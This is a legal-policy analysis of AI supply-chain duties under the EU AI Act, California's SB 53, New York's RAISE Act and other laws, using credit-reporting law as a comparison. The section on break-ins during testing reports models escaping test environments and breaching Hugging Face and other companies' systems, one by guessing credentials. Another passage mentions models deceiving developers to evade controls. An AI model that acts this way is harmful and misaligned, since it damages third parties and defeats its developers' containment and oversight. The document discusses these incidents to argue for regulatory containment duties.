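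The agency and the user share the last duty. Only the user knows why it wants a report, but the agency can refuse to supply one. The user must therefore identify itself and certify its purpose, and the agency must make a reasonable effort to check both, because a dishonest customer can lie about either. The FTC alleged that ChoicePoint had sold credit reports to identity thieves posing as subscribers and had failed to verify their identities or purposes. ChoicePoint settled in 2006 for $10 million in civil penalties and up to $5 million for the victims.

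The most useful part of this arrangement for AI is that it gets reports of mistakes to the firm that can correct them. The user notifies the person, the person reports the mistake to the agency, and the agency asks the furnisher about it. A hiring model is harder to correct than a credit file because no record shows an applicant's "true" ranking, but someone can still check whether the model misread the applicant's degree.

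### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets out the main duties in four articles. *Article 16* (Future of Life Institute page) lists the duties of providers of high-risk systems, and Article 26 covers deployers. *Article 53* (European Commission page) covers providers of general-purpose models, and *Article 55* (Future of Life Institute page) adds duties for models with systemic risk.

In the table, the fine-tuner supplies only a model and the integrator is the provider of a high-risk system. A firm that does both, like B, has the duties in both columns. The numbers in brackets are articles of the Act, and "None" means these provisions impose no such duty.

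| Duty | Developer | Fine-tuner | Integrator | Deployer | Who is well placed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document the model's training and testing | Yes, unless an open-source exception applies (53) | Only its own changes, if it becomes a model provider (53) | None | None | Developer and fine-tuner, each for its own work |
| Test for systemic risks and reduce them | If the model has systemic risk (55) | If it becomes the provider of such a model (55) | None | None | Developer, before release |
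| Protect the model from theft | If the model has systemic risk (55) | If it becomes the provider of such a model (55) | None | None | Whoever holds unpublished weights |
| Assess the finished system | None | None | Yes (16) | None | Integrator, if it knows enough about the model |
| Check that input data suits the purpose | None | None | None | Yes, for data it controls (26) | Deployer |
| Arrange human oversight | None | None | Designs the system to allow it (16) | Assigns competent people (26) | Integrator and deployer together |
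| Keep logs | None | None | Logs it controls (16) | Logs it controls (26) | Whoever runs each part |
| Report serious incidents | If the model has systemic risk (55) | If it becomes the provider of such a model (55) | Yes (73) | Tells the provider and authorities (26) | Deployer first, then integrator |
| Correct a faulty system | None | None | Yes (16) | Suspends use if it suspects a serious enough risk (26) | Integrator, if it can still reach the system |
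| Investigate one person's disputed result | None | None | None | None | Integrator and deployer together |
| Repair open weights that others have downloaded | None | None | None | None | **No one** |
| Retest every product after a shared model changes | None | None | Only its own product, if the change is substantial (43) | None | **No one** |
| Find harm caused by several vendors' systems together | None | None | Analyses interactions where relevant (72) | Reports what it notices (26) | **No one** |

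Nobody can repair every downloaded copy of a model, so every open-weight developer would break a law that required it. A legislature would do better to require these developers to test a model before release and to warn the public if they later find a fault.

Retesting after an update can work if the law divides the job between developers and integrators. Suppose a developer plans to replace a hosted model that 2,000 products use. The developer knows what has changed but can't test every product. Each integrator can test its own if it gets enough notice and can keep using the old version until it has finished. The law can therefore require the developer to give notice and the integrators to test, even though no single firm could do the whole job. The same is true when several vendors' systems interact, as in the hospital example, where only the hospital knows which systems it has connected.

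B and C could investigate a disputed ranking together, but none of these articles requires them to. Other parts of the Act let people complain to an authority and, in some cases, ask the deployer to explain a decision. Neither right obliges B to check whether its tool misread a particular CV, whereas a bank must check a disputed payment.

The Act often limits a duty to what the firm controls, which is fair to the firm but can leave a gap. For example, integrators and deployers must each keep the logs under their control. But *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) points out that an integrator using a model through an API typically can't see the logs on the model developer's servers. Those logs may show what went wrong, and neither the integrator nor the deployer has to keep them.

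### What model developers must tell integrators

An integrator can assess its product properly only if it knows something about the model inside. Article 53 requires the model's provider to give integrators enough documentation to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own obligations. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must supply this documentation without waiting for a request.

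The minimum contents are less helpful than that aim suggests. The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, licence, architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats, technical requirements for integration, and information about the data and how the developer curated it. It does not list evaluation results or known failures. The provider must document evaluation results for the authorities to see on request, but the annex gives the integrator no right to see them.

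B could therefore receive every item on the list and still not know that A's model misreads foreign qualifications. B can reasonably argue that documentation which omits a known weakness doesn't give it "a good understanding" of the model's limitations, as Article 53 requires. B wouldn't need to make that argument if evaluation results and known failures were added to the annex, which the Commission can amend as technology develops.

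Under the open-source exception, A does not have to prepare documentation for authorities or integrators if it publishes the model's weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. A must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content.

The argument for the exception relies on open models already being transparent, which is only partly true. Anyone can download and test them, but B can't tell from the weights which weaknesses A has already found. A short list of known failures would take A very little effort to write and would save thousands of fine-tuners from repeating the same tests. The exception is easier to justify for the longer documents that A would have to write for regulators.

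### Cooperation after a change of provider

When a firm takes over the provider's role from someone else, Article 25(2) requires the first provider to cooperate closely with the new one, unless the first provider has used the opt-out. Under the 2026 amendments, as shown on the European Commission's consolidated page, this cooperation includes documentation sufficient to assess compliance, warnings of known failures and "targeted technical access", where relevant.

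These additions address the main weakness of Annex XII by entitling a new provider to information about known failures. But a firm that has never looked for failures has none to disclose, so the duty works best when the first provider also had to test its system. If an employer turns a general office assistant into a hiring tool, the seller may have no documentation about recruitment. It can hand over what it has, but the employer will probably have to do most of the assessment itself.

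"Targeted" access seems to mean access for a particular purpose. For example, a retailer that has added video analysis to B's tool might need to run several thousand test applications and see the intermediate scores, but it would not normally need B's source code or the model weights. B could give the retailer a test account with higher usage limits and more detailed output than ordinary customers get.

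### Written agreements with suppliers

Article 25(4) covers suppliers to the provider of a high-risk AI system, even when nobody's role has changed. The provider and any firm that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for use in the high-risk system must have a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act.

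The duty to agree in writing on what a supplier will share can apply to fine-tuners that Article 53 does not cover. A firm that fine-tunes a model using 1% of the original training compute will not usually become a model provider, but if it supplies the result to the maker of a hiring tool, it still has to make such an agreement.

Article 25(4) has its own open-source exception, which covers tools, services, processes and components but not general-purpose AI models. It exempts a free program for converting CVs into plain text, but not A's free language model. This fits badly with Article 53, which doesn't require A to prepare documentation for integrators in general. Under Article 25(4), A apparently still has to reach a written agreement with every high-risk provider that uses its model, including those that downloaded it without A's knowledge.

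(A further exception, in Article 2(12), takes open-source AI *systems* outside the Act altogether, unless they are high-risk or fall under the rules on prohibited practices or transparency. It would not help B, because publishing a hiring tool under an open-source licence does not stop it being high-risk.)

Schnurr would limit Article 25(4) to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. Each supplier would collect what it needed from its own suppliers and pass it down the chain. If B bought an agent that used six models and ten web services, dealing with every supplier would require 17 agreements, including one with the agent's seller. Under Schnurr's approach, B would need only the agreement with the seller. The approach also protects a search company whose engine an agent happens to consult while ranking applicants, since the company doesn't know that its engine is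 part of a hiring system.

The drawback is that A would owe B nothing, because downloading a model under a public licence is hardly a contract about B's recruitment tool. The legislature chose to keep open general-purpose models inside Article 25(4), and that choice would have little effect if the provision did not cover developers who don't know their users. A narrow reading would also benefit companies that sell models, including Microsoft, a member of CERRE.

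The Act's preamble suggests a better dividing line, because it refers to inputs that the provider has "incorporated" into its system. B incorporated A's model when it built the tool, but nobody incorporated the search engine. A could meet its duty to B and everyone else by publishing one standard agreement next to the weights, promising to list known failures and announce new ones. The agreement would bind only A, so it should not affect the open-source licence.

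Schnurr distinguishes between information that suppliers "push" to their customers and information that customers "pull" from suppliers. A has to push warnings about updates and newly found faults, because B can't ask about a fault it has never heard of, but B has to request information specific to its own use, since A doesn't know what B is building. Information should also go up the chain, so that A learns of faults found by B's customers and can warn others.

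### What gets lost between model hubs and applications

A firm gets the information it needs only if every firm before it in the chain passes it on. If each firm forwarded 80% of what the next one needed, about half would be left after three handovers (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). Nobody appears to have measured this loss for safety documentation, but researchers have measured it for licences, which should be easier to pass on because they are short, standard texts that developers can copy without understanding the model.

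*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) traced 124,278 chains from training datasets through models on Hugging Face to applications on GitHub. It then examined those under three permissive licences, which allow almost any use as long as people keep the licence text and copyright notice. Of 4,077 models labelled with one of these licences, 95.8% did not include the full text. Large organisations did no better, and only seven of 462 models and datasets from 15 prominent publishers had both the text and a copyright notice.

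Most copyright notices disappeared even when the model's developer had fully documented the model. The researchers found 2,104 links between such a model and an application that used it, and the notice was kept in only 121 of them (5.75%). Notices survived more often between datasets and models, in 16 of 58 cases, though that sample is small.

Not all of the missing notices are breaches. The researchers searched for an exact copy of each notice, so they would have missed one that a developer had reworded. Some applications may download the model when they run instead of distributing a copy, and it is less clear that they have to include the notice. The reason matters less for safety information, however, because whoever reads the application's files will not find the model's terms there.

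Losing a limit on use, such as a ban on military applications, might endanger people, while losing a copyright notice rarely does. An earlier study, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), covers licences that contain such limits. It compared the licences on 362,424 links between models and applications and classed 35.5% as violations of the model's licence. Most of these involved a model with a machine-learning licence inside an application with a permissive one. Only 0.4% of applications using models with machine-learning licences had a licence of the same kind.

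The 35.5% figure depends heavily on how the researchers read these licences. They found violations in only 3.2% of the same links using the compatibility rules behind an EU licensing tool, and in 1.1% using rules from an earlier study. Those older rules largely ignore restrictions specific to machine learning, so they probably miss real conflicts. But Jewitt and colleagues note that machine-learning licences commonly let an application's own code have a different licence, as long as the original terms come with it. A permissive label on the application therefore doesn't prove that its developer removed the model's terms, so the 0.4% is better evidence of what a user sees than of how many developers broke a licence.

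If A's licence forbade using its model to rank job applicants, C would probably never see the ban. This weakens both A's case for relying on the ban and Schnurr's proposal to send safety information along the same route.

Many chains also can't be traced upstream. Jewitt and colleagues found that only 7.1% of about 1.9 million models on Hugging Face declared their training datasets, and 29.6% named the model they were based on. Some of the models that named no base model may have been trained from scratch, but an integrator that finds a fault in one of them doesn't know whom to ask.

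With little effort, a model hub such as Hugging Face could require anyone who uploads a modified model to name the original, and could display the original's licence and known failures on the new model's page. A hub controls the upload form and can stop people from leaving it blank, though it would be a poor choice for safety testing.

### Trade secrets and unequal bargaining power

Suppliers have good reasons not to share everything. Detailed performance figures could help a competitor, and a list of security weaknesses could help an attacker. Answering questions also costs money. A developer with thousands of customers could receive thousands of long questionnaires, many covering far more than the customer needs.

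The Act protects trade secrets unevenly. Article 53 separately protects those in the documentation that goes to integrators. Article 25(5) protects intellectual property and trade secrets under paragraphs 2 and 3, but doesn't mention the written agreements in paragraph 4. For those agreements, Schnurr relies on the preamble, which states that sharing should not compromise a supplier's intellectual property or trade secrets. A supplier will probably get the same protection either way, though a preamble can't create a right that the articles leave out.

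Schnurr addresses the secrecy problem by varying how information is shared according to its sensitivity. A developer can publish a model's purpose and main functions, and share test results with a customer under a confidentiality agreement. For the most sensitive material, such as unfixed vulnerabilities, an independent specialist could inspect it and tell the customer only whether the safeguards are adequate. The parties can arrange this by contract. Sending the information to a regulator instead would be harder to fit within Article 25(4), because the supplier owes its help to the customer.

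To prevent excessive requests, Schnurr would require each request to relate to a specific obligation, and would allow more demanding requests when the component has more influence on the system's risks. B could reasonably ask how A tested its model on CVs in Polish, because B has to assess its tool's accuracy, but it could not demand A's entire training dataset just because it might contain something useful.

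Bargaining power is harder to deal with, because Article 25(4) makes the agreement compulsory but doesn't ensure that the supplier will offer generous terms. If B has a dozen employees and wants to use a large company's model, it will probably have to accept that company's standard contract. The contract may offer no help beyond the public documentation, and B can't threaten to leave if the other large suppliers offer the same terms.

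The Act lets the Commission's AI Office publish model contract terms free of charge. Small firms would benefit most, since they could use the terms without paying a lawyer to draft their own. Schnurr suggests matching each duty of a provider of a high-risk system with the information required to fulfil it and the right channel for sharing that information, starting from the documentation form in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

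But the terms would be voluntary, so a powerful supplier could refuse them. They would carry more weight if national authorities asked suppliers that rejected them to explain how their own contracts gave customers equivalent help. Making the terms compulsory would protect B further, but some suppliers might then refuse to serve high-risk customers. Schnurr worries about this in fields such as medicine, where losing access to a good model could also harm people.

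The terms of the agreement between provider and supplier matter most after an accident. Article 73 requires the high-risk provider to investigate a serious incident and cooperate with the authorities, but it doesn't require the provider's suppliers to help. Their help depends on the agreement under Article 25(4), and a supplier that fears a lawsuit will be reluctant to do more than the agreement requires after a death. A useful agreement would therefore specify who keeps which logs, for how long, and how many days the supplier has to answer the provider's questions.

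### Duties for firms A, B and C

A's duties should fall mostly before release. The Act requires very little of A, because A's model is open-source and poses no systemic risk. A legislature that wanted more could require A to test how easily others can remove the model's refusals, publish the results with a list of known failures, and keep a page where fine-tuners can report new ones. It should not require A to monitor or repair downloaded copies.

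B should do most of the work on the recruitment tool. Under Article 16, B needs a quality management system as well as the conformity assessment, and it must correct the tool if the tool doesn't comply. Because A may tell it almost nothing, B has to test for itself how the model handles CVs. B should also check whether its fine-tuning has weakened the refusals A built into the model, though the Act doesn't clearly require this check. It then has to turn its findings into instructions a recruiter can follow, such as a warning to read applications with foreign degrees by hand.

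C controls the applications and the final decision. It must ensure that the data it feeds into the tool is relevant and representative. If it has reason to think that following the instructions could create a serious enough risk, it must stop using the tool and tell B and the authorities. If C also uses the tool to rank its own staff for promotion, it must inform them and their representatives beforehand. It shouldn't have to inspect the model, because it has neither the access nor the skill.

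Suppose an applicant with an engineering degree from Lagos gets a very low ranking. C has told her that it uses a high-risk system, so she asks for a review. A recruiter reads her CV, sees that the tool has treated her degree as incomplete, and puts her on the shortlist. C reports the mistake to B, which finds the same fault in A's original model. B corrects its tool for every employer and tells A, which adds the fault to its public list, where other fine-tuners can find it.

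The Act clearly requires C to tell her about the system, but much of the rest depends on goodwill or contracts. A legislature could apply the 30-day limit from credit reporting to the review by C and B. The limit would not suit A, because correcting a model can take much longer than correcting a file, but A could add a warning to its list the same day.

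## Choosing training, release or company size as the trigger for frontier developers

Firm A can do most to make its model safe before anyone else has a copy. So can frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, but their mistakes could do far more damage. A law for these companies must specify when the duties it imposes begin. They could begin when a developer starts a large training run, uses the model internally or places it on the market. They could also depend on the company's revenue or spending, regardless of what it does with any one model.

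### Four triggers in California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A dense model with 500 billion parameters would pass that mark after 34 trillion tokens:

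6 × (500 × 10^9) × (34 × 10^12) ≈ 1.02 × 10^26

A frontier developer is a person who has trained such a model, or has "initiated the training" of one and intends to use that much compute. A company that plans a large enough run is therefore covered from the first day of training. Firm A is not covered, because its model used about one thirty-fourth of that compute.

SB 53 attaches different duties to training, release and company size. Under the law, a frontier developer is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

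| Trigger | Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a training run above 10^26 operations | Every frontier developer | Report critical safety incidents, make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk, protect whistleblowers |
| Making the model available to a third party | Every frontier developer | Publish a short report on the model. Large developers add summaries of their risk assessments |
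| Revenue above $500 million | Large frontier developers | Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk |
| Internal use | Large frontier developers | Assess the risks and send the state summaries, normally every three months |

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must involve a model helping with certain weapons, carrying out serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

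According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill requires developers to describe whether and how they manage these risks, but sets no particular standard for doing so. This makes an early trigger easier to justify, because a developer that has just started training can describe its plans but can't yet test the finished model.

The civil penalties in SB 53 apply only to large frontier developers, a category that depends on revenue. A smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident therefore breaks the law without risking these fines, though its employees can still sue if it retaliates against them for reporting a danger.

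### New York's switch from spending to revenue

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is not yet in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 applied to companies that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models (Hunton, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, 2025). The amendments replaced that spending test with California's revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes this change as narrowing the group of companies with additional duties.

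Suppose Firm F has no customers but raises $3 billion from investors, spends $400 million on compute and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. F would have been a large developer under the 2025 version, but under the amended one it is only an ordinary frontier developer. It would not have to publish a safety framework or report on internal use, although its model might be as capable as any on the market.

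The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, otherwise follows California's definitions closely. It covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in New York, and exempts the state's accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research. Large developers must also file a statement identifying themselves and their main owners before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. These statements give the state a list of developers to supervise, which it would otherwise have to compile from news reports and product launches.

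Both states exclude firms B and C from these definitions. A company of any size can use, host or build on someone else's frontier model without becoming a frontier developer.

### A lower line and a market test in the EU

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a model has systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, using evidence such as benchmark results and the number of business users.

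The classification does not depend on revenue. If F placed its model on the EU market, it would have the same systemic-risk duties as a company with billions in sales.

The Act is less clear about when obligations begin. It requires notice to the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the compute threshold, or of the developer learning that it will, which can happen during training. But the duty falls on the "provider", and a developer becomes a model's provider by placing it on the market. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission said obligations for a model run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement."

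These provisions are compatible if the developer later releases the model. The developer has to manage risks throughout training, and the regulator can examine that work after the release. The provisions are harder to reconcile if the developer never releases the model, because there may then be no provider to owe the duty.

The Commission could not investigate breaches of the model duties or impose fines until August 2026, as Tech Policy Press notes. By then, unreleased models had begun breaking into other organisations' computers.

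### Break-ins during testing

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and breached Hugging Face, the model hub. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). In September Google reported that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. Soares writes that the model had found information online and guessed credentials that it treated as allowed in the test.

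None of these organisations had bought or deployed the models that attacked them. A release trigger is meant to protect people once a developer releases a product to them, but it does not protect a company whose servers the model reaches before release.

The EU's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October, after judging the documents they had supplied voluntarily insufficient. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, its questions covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. By 6 December the Commission was reportedly preparing formal investigations, though a spokesperson said only that it was assessing the replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the Act.

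The companies' best defence is Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He called it a stretch to say that an agent is put into service by escaping, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

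An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a different reading. The official said that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping a laboratory.

Scannell has the better argument about "put into service". The phrase refers to supplying a system for its intended purpose, and no developer intended its model to attack Hugging Face. A model can also affect the market without being placed on it, just as a prototype car can roll out of a factory and hit a bus before the manufacturer has started selling it.

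The exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, but this may not help the Commission much. The Act defines such testing as a temporary test of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data. That definition fits a planned trial, such as trying a medical tool in a hospital ward, better than a test that reached the internet by mistake.

The Commission has a stronger argument if the developer had already released the model before the incident or released it afterwards. Article 2(8) covers only activity before release, so it would not protect a new test of a model already on sale. If the developer released the model after the incident, the Commission could ask whether it had assessed and reduced the risks that testing revealed. Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report in which people familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as failures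 of risk assessment during internal research.

The Commission already appears to treat some testing incidents as reportable. According to Soares, it acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a required report about an incident in May, when models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a repository of software packages. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the dangers providers of the most advanced models must address include loss of control and cyber offence. It would be odd to require developers to assess the risk of losing control of a model but let them ignore actual losses of control.

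The remaining case is a model that a developer tests, loses control of and then abandons. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not agreed on how the AI Office can use its powers before a model's release, partly because the Act is product legislation. Other laws, including those on computer crime, may still apply to the break-in itself, but they do not require a developer to secure its test environment in advance.

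California's training trigger avoids the dispute over whether a model is on the market. A developer that has started a training run above 10^26 operations is covered while it tests the model, and a large developer's framework must address internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The state can therefore ask how the developer planned to contain its tests.

However, SB 53 would probably not have required a report on break-ins like these. Critical safety incidents are limited to four categories:

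- someone steals, changes or gains access to the model's weights, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

Public accounts of the summer's break-ins mention no deaths or injuries. Under SB 53, a company that entered Hugging Face's systems, or a hospital's, without causing such harm would not have to report it unless a model had deceived its own developer. New York uses the same four incident categories but shortens the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours. Both laws apply early enough to cover testing, but they define incidents too narrowly for anyone to learn much from it.

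### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that frontier rules should apply to the large companies that develop the most powerful systems. They consider both models and uses poor starting points for these rules. They suggest a company's spending on AI research and development as one possible trigger.

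The case against model-based rules starts with the claim that training compute is a weak measure of what a model can do. But rules based on use can burden thousands of ordinary businesses while missing what happens inside the developer before anyone uses the model.

Some risks also involve the whole company. A developer's security team protects many models, and the same managers decide how much testing to do before each release. A thief might steal a training method that works for all the developer's models. Writing a separate safety plan for each model would repeat much of the work and could miss dangers that arise when staff use several models together.

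The testing incidents support this part of the argument. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider facing restrictions could say it had shut down the model in question and moved to another. If the first model escaped because the test environment was badly isolated, the next one could escape too. An order requiring the company to repair its test environment would apply whichever model it tested next.

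On the functional view, size is a poor guide to what a company does. A law that relied on revenue alone would cover a supermarket chain with $50 billion in revenue that never trains a model, but miss F, which has no revenue and trains a very powerful one. Firm E, which removed the refusals from A's model and published the result, could be one person with a rented computer.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test partly answers this objection, because spending on AI research measures an activity, whereas revenue mainly measures whether a company can afford to comply. If the threshold were $1 billion a year, F would be covered in any year it spent that much on AI research, even if it sold nothing. The supermarket would not be covered unless it also spent that much on AI research.

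A spending test low enough to cover E would also apply to universities and thousands of small businesses, so a law aimed at large laboratories shouldn't try to cover it. But the possibility that a small company could build a dangerous model is a good reason to keep some duties that don't depend on size. California's legislators wrote in the findings at the start of SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and require further legislation.

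California and New York combine the two approaches. In both states, training triggers the obligations, and revenue determines how much the developer must do. This avoids regulating the supermarket, but F still has fewer duties because it lacks sales, even though that doesn't make its model less capable.

### Roles by function in South Korea, Colorado and India

Other governments divide the value chain mainly by role. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, distinguishes companies that develop and supply AI from those that use such AI to offer products or services. It regulates both as operators and classes people and organisations that only receive the product as users. B would be an operator, but employer C would probably be a user, with far fewer duties than a deployer has in the EU. Although the Act assigns duties by function across the chain, its implementing decree also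 sets a 10^26 compute threshold for additional safety duties at the frontier.

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, before the earlier law took effect. The new law applies from January 2027 to automated systems that materially influence important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and loans. It keeps the division between developers, which must document their systems for customers, and deployers, which must inform the people affected. B and C fit these roles easily, but F does not, because the law doesn't cover a model, however capable, that nobody uses to make decisions about people.

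India's non-binding AI governance guidelines of November 2025 recommend relying on existing laws for now. They propose grading liability by the function an actor performs, the level of risk and whether the actor took due care. They also raise the question of how Indian law's category of "intermediary", written for services that carry other people's content, should apply to systems that generate their own. That question resembles the American dispute over whether Public Data was only passing on court records.

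A role-based law works well when a product reaches an identifiable person through a series of companies. It is less useful when the danger arises inside the first company. Korea's compute threshold addresses that case, while Colorado's law and India's guidelines mostly leave frontier developers to other rules.

### Ways around each trigger

A developer can respond to a threshold by reorganising its work instead of making it safer, and the laws deal with some kinds of reorganisation better than others.

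| Way around | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting work between affiliates | Adds their revenue, but does not expressly add their compute | Also treats a group "acting in concert" as one person | Covers a company that has a model developed for it |
| Transferring the model | The company that trained it remains the developer | Same, with a new filing when ownership changes | Covers whoever places it on the market under its own name |
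| Staying just below the compute line | Yearly recommendations on updating the definitions | Recommended updates in yearly reports from 2028 | The Commission can classify the model anyway |
| Never releasing the model | Covered from the start of training | Covered if developed or operating in New York | Disputed |

Suppose one subsidiary of a large company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, and a second subsidiary trains it further with 4 × 10^25. The result is a frontier model because AGORA's copy of SB 53 counts later fine-tuning as well as the original run, and the total of 1.2 × 10^26 is above the 10^26 threshold. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to the compute that "the person has used", and each subsidiary could argue that it used less than 10^26.

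California's affiliate rule doesn't answer this argument, because it appears only in the revenue test. A court could still reject the argument, since SB 53 requires a liberal reading that serves its purposes. New York's wording is safer because its definition of "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert", which describes the two subsidiaries well.

The same calculation is harder when the two companies have no connection. If the first publishes its weights and the second downloads them, they are not acting in concert. Counting the total compute against the last company to train the model would make the second company a frontier developer, along with any firm that added a millionth of the compute to an open model already above the threshold. Neither state has an equivalent of the EU's one-third test for modifications, which would distinguish these cases.

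The revenue test also has a loophole, because it counts only the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, which are companies that control it, are controlled by it or share a controlling owner with it. A technology company that owns 30% of a laboratory, supplies its computers and buys most of its output may not be an affiliate. The laboratory's counted revenue could then stay below $500 million even though it has the resources of a much larger group.

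A company can release a model that another company trained and transferred to it. Under SB 53, a developer that sells its model to an unrelated buyer has made it available to a third party, so the developer must publish a report. The buyer can then offer the model to the public without becoming a frontier developer, because it has not trained any model.

A transfer within a corporate group is a bigger problem, because the subsidiary that trained the model could argue that its sister company is not a third party, and the sister company could argue that it is not a developer. New York's 2025 version partly addressed this by transferring the developer's duties to a buyer that received full intellectual property rights, but the amended Act dropped that rule. It requires large developers to file a new statement when a model's ownership changes, so the state learns of the transfer, but it doesn't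 clearly move the safety duties to the buyer.

The EU handles transfers better because its market test applies to whoever supplies the model under their own name. But the new provider may not know how the model was trained.

Staying below a compute line can be cheap. The developer of the model with 500 billion parameters could train it on 33 trillion tokens instead of 34 trillion:

6 × (500 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) = 9.9 × 10^25

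Training on 3% less text would barely change what the model can do, but the developer would no longer be covered in California. The EU's power to classify models below its threshold is the best of the three answers to this problem, because it lets the regulator look at capabilities. However, developers may not know their status until the Commission decides.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It has to consider whether companies can tell before training if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check. A simple numerical threshold makes both easier. But the department must also keep the definitions aimed at the actual frontier, which is hard to do with a simple threshold as training methods improve.

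A developer can avoid a pure release trigger entirely by never releasing its model, and it can still profit from using the model itself. F could use its model to write software, design better models or trade shares. In the EU, F could also call all of this "testing". A functional reading would look at what F's staff do with the model. If hundreds of engineers rely on it for their daily work, F has arguably put the system built on it into service for its own use, and the "testing" label should count for no more than any other disclaimer. The system would then lose the testing exemption, but F still would not clearly be the provider of a general-purpose model.

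### Starting duties in stages

Release still has advantages as a trigger. Anyone can see that a product is on sale, whereas a regulator may not know about a training run unless the developer reports it. Starting every duty at training would also waste work, because some runs fail and others produce models that are less capable than planned.

A legislature could avoid both problems by starting each duty when it becomes useful. A developer planning a training run above the compute threshold would notify the regulator and secure the weights. Before giving the model tools or network access, even in a test, it would check that the environment was isolated and that someone could stop the model. It would assess wider risks before letting staff use the model extensively, and publish the results before release.

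Company size could then determine how much a developer has to write, but not whether it has to contain its tests. F might send the regulator a five-page plan while a company with $20 billion in revenue might publish a full framework, but both would have to keep their models out of Hugging Face's servers during tests.

The law would also need a broader definition of an incident. A developer should have to report any time its model enters an outside system without permission, whether or not anyone is hurt. This would produce more reports, some of them about trivial events, and the regulator would need staff to read them. But the developer would have to explain how the model got out while there was still time to repair the test environment before someone was injured.

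## Enforcing a functional rule with fair notice

A regulator can keep a list of the few companies that train frontier models, but it can't easily do so for the thousands of firms that fine-tune models or build them into products. Most of these firms therefore have to work out for themselves whether a definition based on conduct covers them. Some will get it wrong, occasionally on purpose. The regulator has to find these errors and penalize them enough to deter them. It also has to respect fair notice, the principle that people should be able to find out what the law requires before being punished for breaking it.

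### How mistakes come to light in credit reporting

No federal office checks a company's classification before the company starts selling reports on people. Once sales begin, the FTC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), banking regulators, state attorneys general and the people in the reports can all bring cases.

Regulators most easily notice firms that advertise a regulated use, as Spokeo did. Private suits depend on someone learning that a report exists, usually from an employer's adverse-action notice. But if a vendor has wrongly decided that its scores are not consumer reports, its customers will probably send no notices, so applicants won't know there is anything to challenge.

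The cost of a violation depends mainly on whether it was wilful. After a negligent violation, a person can recover only the losses they can prove, plus legal costs. After a wilful one, they can instead claim statutory damages of $100 to $1,000 without proving any loss, and a court can add punitive damages. Lawyers can combine claims for statutory damages in a class action much more easily because they don't have to calculate each person's loss.

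Suppose B has scored 200,000 American applicants without following the Fair Credit Reporting Act, and a court decides that B is a consumer reporting agency. If B wilfully violated the Act once for each applicant, it would owe between $20 million and $200 million. If B was only negligent and 50 applicants could each prove a loss of $10,000, it would owe $500,000 plus their legal costs.

### Reasonable mistakes after *Safeco*

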